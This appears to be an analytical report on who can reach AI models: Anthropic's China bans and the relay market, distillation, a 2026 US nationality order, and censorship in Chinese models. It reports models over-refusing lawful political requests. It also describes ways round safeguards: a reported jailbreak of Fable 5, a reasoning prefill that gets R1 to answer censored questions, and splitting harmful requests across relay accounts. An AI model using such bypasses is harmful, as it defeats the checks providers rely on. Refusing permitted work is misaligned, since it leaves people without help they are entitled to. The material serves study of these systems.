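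Many people in China want Claude anyway, especially programmers. Academics and engineers there told WIRED they preferred it to Chinese models for writing code. Most of the effort to keep them out comes from Anthropic. China's firewall is another obstacle on the mainland, but the Chinese government is not especially keen to stop developers from using American models, according to the researcher Zilan Qian (*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, 2026).

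### From a country list to passport checks

Claude opened to the public in July 2023, in the United States and Britain only. Anthropic has since added many countries but never mainland China, as Yuan (2026) recounts in *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* require users to follow the company's list of supported countries, and its commercial terms require the same of businesses. Anthropic first checked users' IP addresses, phone numbers and payment cards.

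Those checks missed Chinese companies with offices abroad, because a subsidiary in Singapore can have a real Singaporean address, phone number and bank card. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore banned companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for military purposes or to improve competing models.

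Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. The rule also covers companies that get Claude through a cloud provider, and Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder. The rule is hard to enforce automatically because an IP address doesn't show who owns a company.

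In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, collects. One version of Anthropic's help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons it might ban someone after this check. Another version, apparently later, omits that reason and adds checks on organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week after Anthropic announced the policy (Osawa, in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*). The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

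Large Chinese companies still found ways to use Claude. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial had given staff corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions (*Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026)). According to Free Press Journal, the engineers used VPNs, while other companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's. This reportedly violated Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law.

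In response, Anthropic began monitoring signs other than addresses and documents, such as the time zone set on a user's computer, which a VPN doesn't change. Claude Code also contained a hidden check that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese AI lab, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. An Anthropic employee called it an experiment, begun in March, to stop account abuse. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese companies, reacted by banning its staff from using Claude Code.

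In September, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported a new wave of account closures among staff of Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft in China (Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*). Both employers are American, so the ownership rule doesn't apply to them, but the location rule does. Anthropic reportedly identified one account registered in Singapore because of its activity on a Sunday that was a working day in China, where people work some weekends to make up for public holidays. In October, users in several places, including Russia, said they had lost accounts for using VPNs, although Anthropic had announced no policy change (Jin (2026), in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN*).

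Anthropic's updated policy took effect on 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, it makes access to Claude depend on both location and ownership, and connecting from an unsupported area or reselling access without authorisation can lead to an identity check.

### How a relay hides the user

Resale matters because many people in China no longer have their own accounts. They use relays outside China, known in China as transfer stations, which forward their requests through the relays' accounts.

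A user in China can pass an accurate IP address check by going through a relay in a permitted country, because the provider sees only the relay's address. The phone number, card and passport behind the account may also be genuine, but they belong to whoever opened it. A VPN hides much less, because its user still needs an account, which Anthropic can connect with one person's payments, documents and working hours. A relay mixes many people's requests under the same accounts.

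Closing an account does a relay little harm if it can buy another. Qian describes a chain of separate businesses in which some supply accounts, some run relays, and others resell access to the public. Few do more than one or two of these jobs, so the others can keep operating if Anthropic shuts one down. Qian says suppliers get past identity checks by using faked documents or recruiting people in poorer countries to complete the checks. The evidence for the recruiting is fairly thin, since it comes from informal conversations and desk research, but similar markets exist. Traders sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each to people who wanted accounts with Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that verifies users by their eyes.

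The best measurements of relays come from Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, and its count later passed 80,000, as Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. A longer search would also find existing relays that the first scan missed, so the number of relays may not have grown sevenfold. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so about nine in ten would have stayed up even if the largest host had removed all of its relays.

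Team Cymru also found that over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in one cluster in the United States. In eight days in late August, these addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. This is good evidence that people in China were using the relays heavily, but the researchers could not read the prompts or replies, so they could not tell what the traffic was for.

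Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic, uploading about 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. It would also be consistent with ordinary programming, because a coding assistant may send long files and the whole conversation so far with each request and receive only a few lines back.

The number of relays doesn't show what share of the people in China who want Claude manage to get it. One relay may serve a single programmer and another may serve thousands. The cluster had about 13 Chinese or Hong Kong addresses for each relay, and multiplying that by 80,000 relays gives roughly a million addresses. That isn't a reliable count of Claude users, because Team Cymru didn't choose the cluster at random, an office can share one address, one person can use several, and many relays also offer other companies'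 models. Even a reliable count wouldn't be enough to work out the share, since nobody has measured how many people tried and failed to get Claude, or would have used it if it had been easy.

### Why Claude costs less through a relay

Qian found that Claude is cheaper in China despite the ban. Relays usually charge one yuan, about 14 American cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Providers bill by the token, a short piece of text, and relays sell tokens at 70% to 90% below the official price.

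Part of the discount comes from getting access cheaply. Relay operators and their suppliers collect free trial credit on many new accounts, resell other customers' unused allowances, and exploit discounts for companies and universities. They also split one flat-rate subscription among several people, which is profitable because heavy use costs far less on a subscription than by the token. Some accounts probably cost the operator almost nothing because they were bought with stolen cards, but Qian could not establish how many.

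Relays can also cheat their customers. Someone who asks for Anthropic's best model may get a cheaper Anthropic model, or a Chinese one, under the wrong name. Qian reports that researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 such services and found widespread substitution. On a set of medical questions, access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, compared with about 84% for the real model. The customer may notice only that difficult tasks go badly. A relay can run up a customer's bill by using more tokens than the work requires. Some of that waste is unavoidable, because switching between accounts loses stored text that the provider would otherwise process at a much lower price.

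The third source of income may be the customers' data. A relay can keep every prompt and reply that passes through it. Other developers can train models on records of programming work, which are valuable because they contain real problems, the model's attempts to solve them and often some sign of which answer worked. Several Chinese developers have said that relays offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from the records. Qian treats this as unverified. Collections of Claude's outputs with no clear origin do circulate online, but they could have come from elsewhere. Some users also worry about fraud or blackmail, since prompts can contain private information and company code.

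So the ban does burden users, though more through lost privacy and uncertainty about which model they are getting than through expense. Many accept this. WIRED reports that start-ups and other professional users choose relays because they offer steadier access than a personal account that Anthropic may close at any time.

### Copying Claude through false accounts

One of Anthropic's reasons for the ban is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The cheaper model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without the full cost of developing them. Anthropic and other leading providers forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

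In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Yuan. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Someone checking accounts one at a time might therefore see nothing odd, so Anthropic would have to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike. One proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

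OpenAI and another American developer made similar disclosures the same month, according to Just Security. In April, a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI jointly warned that AI companies based in China were distilling American models on a large scale.

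Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread the proxy networks as something a few labs built to copy models. In Qian's account, the networks belong to a much larger market whose customers include professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. Lawfare likewise says that a wide range of users finance the relays. Qian's description and the one Qian criticizes could both be true, because a lab can rent capacity from a network that also serves students, and the students' requests would help to hide the lab's.

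If relays do sell their records, a Chinese lab could buy Claude's answers from a relay operator without sending Anthropic a request, and closing the lab's own accounts would achieve little. However, the lab would have less control over the questions and couldn't be sure that the answers came from Claude, since relays substitute other models.

### What the ban achieves

The ban works best on organisations that can't risk breaking a contract. JPMorgan Chase told its Hong Kong staff to stop using Claude in 2026 because of the licensing terms, and Goldman Sachs had already restricted it there, according to NDTV. JPMorgan acted days after Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two models on US government orders, so general nervousness may have contributed. Both banks are American, but Anthropic says its main concern is companies under Chinese control. Ant and ByteDance were much closer to that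 description but kept their access for some time.

For individuals, the ban adds risk and inconvenience. Yuan describes people losing new accounts within a minute and trading theories about what triggers a closure. One user, who at first wrote to Claude only in English to avoid attention, kept an account for more than a year before Anthropic closed it, saying the user seemed to be under 18. Some people presumably give up, but no figures show how many. Others have little trouble. Qian describes using Claude in mainland China through a VPN without ever having to pass an identity check.

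Anthropic's share prospectus suggests that closures often come late, after customers have already spent a great deal. Customers whom the company later found to have broken its rules provided about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Yuan estimates this revenue at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and says that Chinese users obviously contributed a large part. The Chinese share is a guess, because the figure covers every kind of violation in every country.

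It is also unclear whether the ban slows Chinese AI development. In June 2026, Fortune judged DeepSeek's latest model about as good as American models released in February and March. A gap of a few months could have many causes, including chip supply, and no one can observe how large it would have been without the ban.

Qian's most serious criticism is that blocking accounts may make dangerous use harder to trace. A terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same relays as a student in Shanghai. Anthropic would see only the relay's account, and if it banned that account, the user could move to another. Someone could also split a harmful project across many accounts so that each request looked innocent.

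This is a weakness in safeguards that rely on knowing who the customer is. But Qian goes too far in saying that the relay operator, not the American provider, controls how the model runs for these users. A relayed request for Claude still has to reach Anthropic's systems, where the company can filter the question and the answer. Anthropic can't see who the user is or much of their history, though, which matters most for requests that are dangerous only in combination.

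Lifting the ban wouldn't remove the relays either. They would still attract people who wanted low prices or wanted to hide. Anthropic also couldn't simply open for business in China, where an AI service must register with the authorities and pass a security assessment. But the ban has probably made the relay market larger, because people who would otherwise have paid Anthropic directly use relays instead.

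### People blocked in permitted countries

Tighter checks also catch people the rule doesn't cover. In October 2026, Russian citizens living abroad said Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One of them lives in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others reported the same from Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy doesn't mention nationality, and the company had not commented.

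If these reports are accurate, Anthropic was treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives, which is bound to misclassify emigrants. But the reports come from the users themselves, and some may have left out an earlier connection from Russia. Nationality also can't fully explain the Chinese cases. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check and kept their accounts, while another passed on 31 October but lost access after a second review on 12 November, according to EconoTimes.

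Long-standing customers can be suspended by mistake too. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 describes paying for Claude for more than two years before Anthropic suspended the account in June 2026 over "suspicious signals" that the user might be in an unsupported country. Anthropic refunded the subscription, but a refund doesn't restore the work someone was doing with the account.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how common such mistakes are. According to Yuan, the company closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 closures, about 11% of those appealed. These figures cover all kinds of violations worldwide, and many of the closed accounts may have been automated spam whose owners had no reason to appeal. Some wrongly banned users won't have appealed, and others will have lost. Some successful appeals may also have come from people who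 really were in China, where users have shared templates for appeal letters since at least 2024.

The burden of proving location falls more heavily on individual users than on relays. A relay can replace a closed account, often within hours, and its customers may barely notice. The Russian in New Zealand has only one identity and one passport, and users told Meduza that the bans affected people abroad who had no residence permit. A permit or visa would be better evidence of location than a passport, but Anthropic lists neither among its common examples of accepted documents. A recent immigrant may have only one of the listed documents, a passport from the country they left.

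## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models

Anthropic's own restrictions depend on where customers are and who owns them, but in June 2026 the US government ordered the company to restrict its two newest models by nationality. Anthropic decided it couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. A consultant quoted in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) said no government had previously told a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

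Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

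On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night but kept its older models running. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

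### What the government feared and how Anthropic answered

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the problem was grave and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

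Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same abilities without any bypass. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

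Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had found. This is relevant evidence, though Anthropic's own product was at stake, and the government has offered less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), but that evaluation doesn't seem to be public.

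The order was also much broader than the stated fear. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the order applied to every foreigner, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. One possible reason is that Anthropic already barred users in China, and relays had shown that bans on particular countries can be easy to evade. But a relay could also evade a nationality rule by using accounts that Americans had opened with genuine documents, and an American could send the model's answers to someone abroad.

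### Why nationality is harder to check than location

An internet address gives some indication of a user's location, but no network signal shows nationality. It can't distinguish an American in a Chicago café from a Korean student at the next table. A provider has to ask users for their nationality and then check the answer. Anthropic's sign-up form didn't ask, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street.

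Nationality matters here because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A manufacturer can comply by checking the engineers who work on its controlled designs, since it knows who they are and there may be only a few dozen. Anthropic, by contrast, said it had released its model to hundreds of millions of people.

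Even a passport doesn't always show whether someone is a "foreign person". North Dakota State University's guide *What is the definition of a US vs. a foreign person?* classes US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and certain protected people, such as some refugees, as US persons. Under the order, an Indian citizen with a green card could therefore use the models but one on a student visa could not, even though their passports would look the same. A service that rejected every foreign passport would wrongly block the green-card holder.

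The order did make dual nationality easier to deal with. Export rules often treat countries differently, so an exporter has to decide which country a dual national belongs to. In unclear cases, BIS looks at the person's family, job and financial ties, according to its guidance on *Deemed exports*. This order covered every foreign country, so Anthropic would have needed to know only whether someone was a US person.

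A compliant service might also have needed to know its users' locations. The letter covered exports to any destination as well as to any foreign person. If using a model counts as exporting it, an American citizen on holiday in Paris would also have needed a licence. Anthropic's description of the order mentions only foreign nationals, so the company may have read it more narrowly. Under the broader reading, the service would have had to check everyone's status and then their location, and a VPN could defeat the location check.

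It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export at all. A user receives the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the rule still excludes object code. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law covered it.

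If the doubters are right, the deemed-export rule applied to few people beyond the foreign employees who handle the weights, and Anthropic had no legal duty to check its American customers' nationality. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument when it sued the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### What selective compliance would have required

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check three groups: individual subscribers, the people behind business accounts, and its own staff.

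Individual subscribers would have had to upload a document. Anthropic already had a system for this, and a check typically takes under five minutes. But the system verifies identity, and many of the documents it accepts don't show citizenship. Most states leave citizenship off driver's licences, and foreigners on visas can get them, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. A birth certificate is evidence of citizenship but lacks the photo Anthropic requires. Many Americans without a passport would therefore have had trouble proving their citizenship.

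No one has published an estimate of how long all this would have taken, but an invented example gives a rough idea. Suppose 10 million Americans applied and 5% of the checks needed five minutes of human review. That would take about 42,000 hours, so 200 reviewers working 40 hours a week would need just over five weeks, about twice as long as the shutdown lasted. But once the system was ready, the other 95% could have regained access within minutes of applying.

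Business accounts are a much harder problem, because Anthropic often can't see who is using them. If an American insurer built a customer-service chatbot on Fable 5, for example, Anthropic would receive requests from the insurer's computers, and the insurer would have to establish the nationality of every policyholder who used the chatbot. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies can also access a model through internal tools and automated agents, and that foreign employees or contractors may use it indirectly. The firm advised companies to identify who had access, which suggests that many didn't know.

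Other businesses got the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which put one more company between Anthropic and the user. A company incorporated abroad also counts as a foreign person under the rules, so an American working for a London bank would probably have lost the access they had through the bank.

Anthropic's own staff would have been the easiest people to sort by nationality. American employers have to check that new staff may legally work in the country, so Anthropic should have known who its foreign employees were. R Street argues that the deemed-export rule made compliance "completely impossible", since nobody can geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in a San Francisco office, but Anthropic didn't need geofencing to identify its own employees. The difficulty was that excluding them could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government,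 as Rozenshtein notes.

Barring only foreign nationals would still have shut out most of the world. According to Gordon, institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for finding security weaknesses. They would have lost that access even if every nationality check had worked.

Anthropic's explanation is convincing for the night of 12 June, when it had a few hours and faced criminal penalties, but less so for the next two and a half weeks. During that time, the company could have readmitted individual Americans as they proved their status and kept the models off for businesses. Anthropic doesn't discuss this option in either of its statements on the shutdown. It may have thought a system for this was not worth building, since it called the order a misunderstanding and hoped to restore access soon. Reddie (2026),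 in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Americans who lost the models had a reason to complain to their own government.

### The identity checks in the privacy policy

Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order, according to the policy text preserved by ConductAtlas. It added that the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity. The policy took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 had returned for users everywhere. These dates don't fit some people's theory that the change was preparation for letting only Americans back in.

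The terms also cover too few people to have met the order. They apply only to consumer accounts, not to Team or Enterprise plans or the developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said that the update affected "a small subset of users" and was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". Anthropic had been checking some users' documents since April, so it could have tried to adapt those checks without waiting for the new policy, but there is no good evidence that it did.

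Some web pages nevertheless reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with nationality controls. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) published this as fact, then corrected it on 22 June, when Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. Four members of Congress also wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about the model's "continued unavailability" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

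### How the models came back

Access returned in two steps, neither of which involved checking users' nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A provider can apply this rule fairly easily because it knows which organisations hold its accounts. A French engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5, the more powerful model, while Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained off for everyone.

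Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

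The technical fix was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It applies to users of every nationality, so it doesn't depend on knowing who they are. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, which affects programmers everywhere.

The agreement may not last. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the exact commitments remain undisclosed and that the government set no criteria for bringing the controls back. Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar actions again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The published terms don't require Anthropic to build a way to check nationality, so another order like the first would probably shut the models off for everyone again.

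## National speech rules in Chinese models and localised ChatGPT

Some governments restrict what AI models may say. A company can comply by filtering its service or by training the model to avoid certain subjects. China is the best place to compare the two methods because Chinese companies use both, and many publish their models' weights. Researchers can therefore run a model without its developer's filters and see which restrictions remain.

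Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that may harm national security. The rules apply to services in China, but they also affect people elsewhere.

### Filters around Chinese chatbots

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found filters on both questions and answers in five Chinese chatbots. They put 80 sensitive questions to each chatbot in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asking each version five times in March 2025. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers, which often revealed text that the website hid.

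When asked who leads China, Alibaba's chatbot Qwen wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping. The answer reached the browser, but the website replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. Since the model had answered, the restriction was in the website's filter.

Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. These figures count only blocks by filters, so a low number doesn't mean a service is open. Doubao's model may refuse more questions itself, which would leave fewer for its filter to block. Liu and colleagues later counted every kind of refusal and found that Doubao refused more requests about politics in China than any other Chinese model they tested.

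Filters were very consistent on questions but not on answers. Of the 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked in all five runs. A model words its answer differently each time, so it may not always include whatever the filter looks for.

These five companies apparently left their filters on for users abroad, though they could easily have switched them off. Ablove and colleagues also tested the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, and the blocking was the same in all three, according to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. So the filters enforced one country's speech rules regardless of the user's location.

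### What remains in DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, avoids many political subjects even without the company's filters. To measure this, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, had to separate restrictions specific to R1 from refusals that most models share, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts about Chinese politics was little help because many asked for something harmful, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the collection.

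The researchers therefore gathered new questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any that one of three reference models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, treated as unsafe, and then kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on these questions is 100% only because the researchers chose them this way.

A separate test by Naseh and colleagues better shows how thorough the restrictions are. They generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and over 90% of the questions on another 20. Even on the Great Leap Forward, the least censored subject, it avoided two-thirds of the questions.

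R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of the 10,030 cases and declined to answer in the other 2.7%, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of them. When the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

The restrictions also depended on language. R1 censored 99.6% of the same questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The restrictions were easy to get round. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it gave a stock answer or a refusal. When the researchers started the reasoning for it with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary, R1 fully answered 97.86% of the questions. It also summarised and translated articles on forbidden subjects with no sign of censorship.

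Alibaba's QwQ-32B provides the most direct comparison between weights and serving layer. When Naseh and colleagues ran the downloaded model on the same 10,030 questions, it clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, though the researchers give no figure. The contrast with R1 is somewhat exaggerated because they chose questions that R1 had failed to answer, so any other model would probably look more open on them. But since the downloaded model refused so few, most of QwQ's restrictions must have been in the website.

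### What a refusal shows about its source

Researchers who can't download a model have to infer the source of a refusal from its form. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, did this with 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They asked the models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, always with the same simple request to describe the person. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals, which they divided into three types:

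- An **error refusal** is an error message in place of an answer. DeepSeek's programming interface, for instance, sometimes returned "Content Exists Risk", as *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports.
- A **canned refusal** is a fixed text that appears in response to many different prompts.
- A **generated refusal** is any other refusal, usually with wording that varies.

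Noels and colleagues treat errors and canned texts as signs of a filter, and generated refusals as signs of training. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini produced errors. Canned texts came mainly from two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. Every model generated some refusals.

The inference is reasonable for errors but weaker for canned texts, because a model can learn a fixed sentence in training. Naseh and colleagues show R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs refusing with the same sentence, although neither was running behind DeepSeek's filters. A generated refusal also may not be censorship, since some models said they didn't know who the person was.

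The models often refused to answer about people from their developer's own country. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China, and the Russian models when asked about people born in Russia. With its default safety settings, Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Both Russian models also refused often in Russian, but DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, which is hard to explain as a rule for a Chinese audience.

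A model may refuse a political prompt for reasons unrelated to any national rule. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model refused the most, at 63%, while Qwen 2.5 refused 39% and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 26%. No American law requires Llama to be so cautious. Its refusals probably come from blunt safety training that reacts to anything contentious.

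Matched questions deal with this problem better. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired questions about China with similar ones about other places, for example matching the Tiananmen Square killings with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but answered the other. A pair counted even if only one of the several Chinese models did this, but general caution can't easily explain the difference.

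### The same request in different countries

Liu and colleagues matched requests even more closely. They wrote 72 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a strike or writing an opinion piece about the minimum wage. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the share of requests in English that the models refused.

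| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The gap of 62 percentage points between China and a foreign democracy is strong evidence that the Chinese models treat domestic politics differently. Kimi offered a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The models were also especially reluctant to help people organise, even in support of the government. They refused 54% of requests to organise pro-government activity, compared with 24% of requests just to express support. This resembles China's censorship of social media, which earlier research found was aimed more at collective action than at criticism.

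When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese, the gap was much smaller, about 18 points, partly because the models more often gave vague or partial help instead of refusing. Counting those answers as failures to help raises the gap to 32 points.

The place name in the request acts as a contextual trigger, but it indicates where the activity is, which may not be where the user is. A student in Toronto who wants help with a petition in Chengdu would probably be refused, while someone in Chengdu asking about a petition in Toronto would probably get help. Both outcomes would be wrong if the rule were meant for people in China.

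The study can't show how much of this behaviour is in the weights. Liu and colleagues accessed the leading Chinese models through online services and counted blocks by the services' filters as refusals, including the "data inspection failed" error that Ablove and colleagues had traced to Qwen's filter. The 86.1% therefore reflects both filters and training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's status, acknowledges the same limit on tests through cloud services.

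People can run the two open-weight models without any company's filter, and these models still refused 14.6 points more often when a request concerned China. This suggests that at least part of the difference is in the weights and would remain if someone in another country hosted the models.

The evidence is limited, though, because the figure averages a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an American one, Llama-3.1-8B. If Llama treated every country alike, Qwen's own gap would be about 29 points. But the large American models also refused more when requests concerned China, so Llama may account for some of the averaged gap. Their refusals also suggest that Chinese law may not explain the whole pattern. An American model may have learned that organising a protest in China is dangerous for the person who asks.

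### When someone else runs the model

A rule in the serving layer no longer applies when someone else hosts the model. Anyone who downloads QwQ-32B gets a model that answers almost all the questions R1 avoids. That may not trouble the Chinese government much if most people in China use the official services. But a government can't rely on these filters to control what its citizens read if they can run the same model at home.

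A rule in the weights has the opposite problem, because it also applies in countries whose laws don't require it. A newspaper in Brazil that runs R1 on its own computers will get the Chinese government's position on Taiwan unless it takes steps to avoid this. Its readers may not notice, since a stock answer isn't labelled as shaped by a foreign government's rules.

The newspaper could remove the rule. Perplexity, an American AI search company, further trained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to the resulting model, R1-1776, and found no censored answers. But the retraining may have made it less accurate. In 600 comparisons, two AI judges preferred answers from the original R1, with the start of its reasoning written for it, 58% and 62.5% of the time. For example, R1-1776 had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin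 as a student leader at Tiananmen. Others have removed R1's restrictions by editing or compressing its weights, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Most people who use a downloaded model will not remove its restrictions in any of these ways.

A rule in a model's weights can also be lost in distillation. Naseh and colleagues tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found censorship in no more than 0.3% of responses. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* states that R1's censorship carries over to distilled models, but very little of it seems to have carried over to these six.

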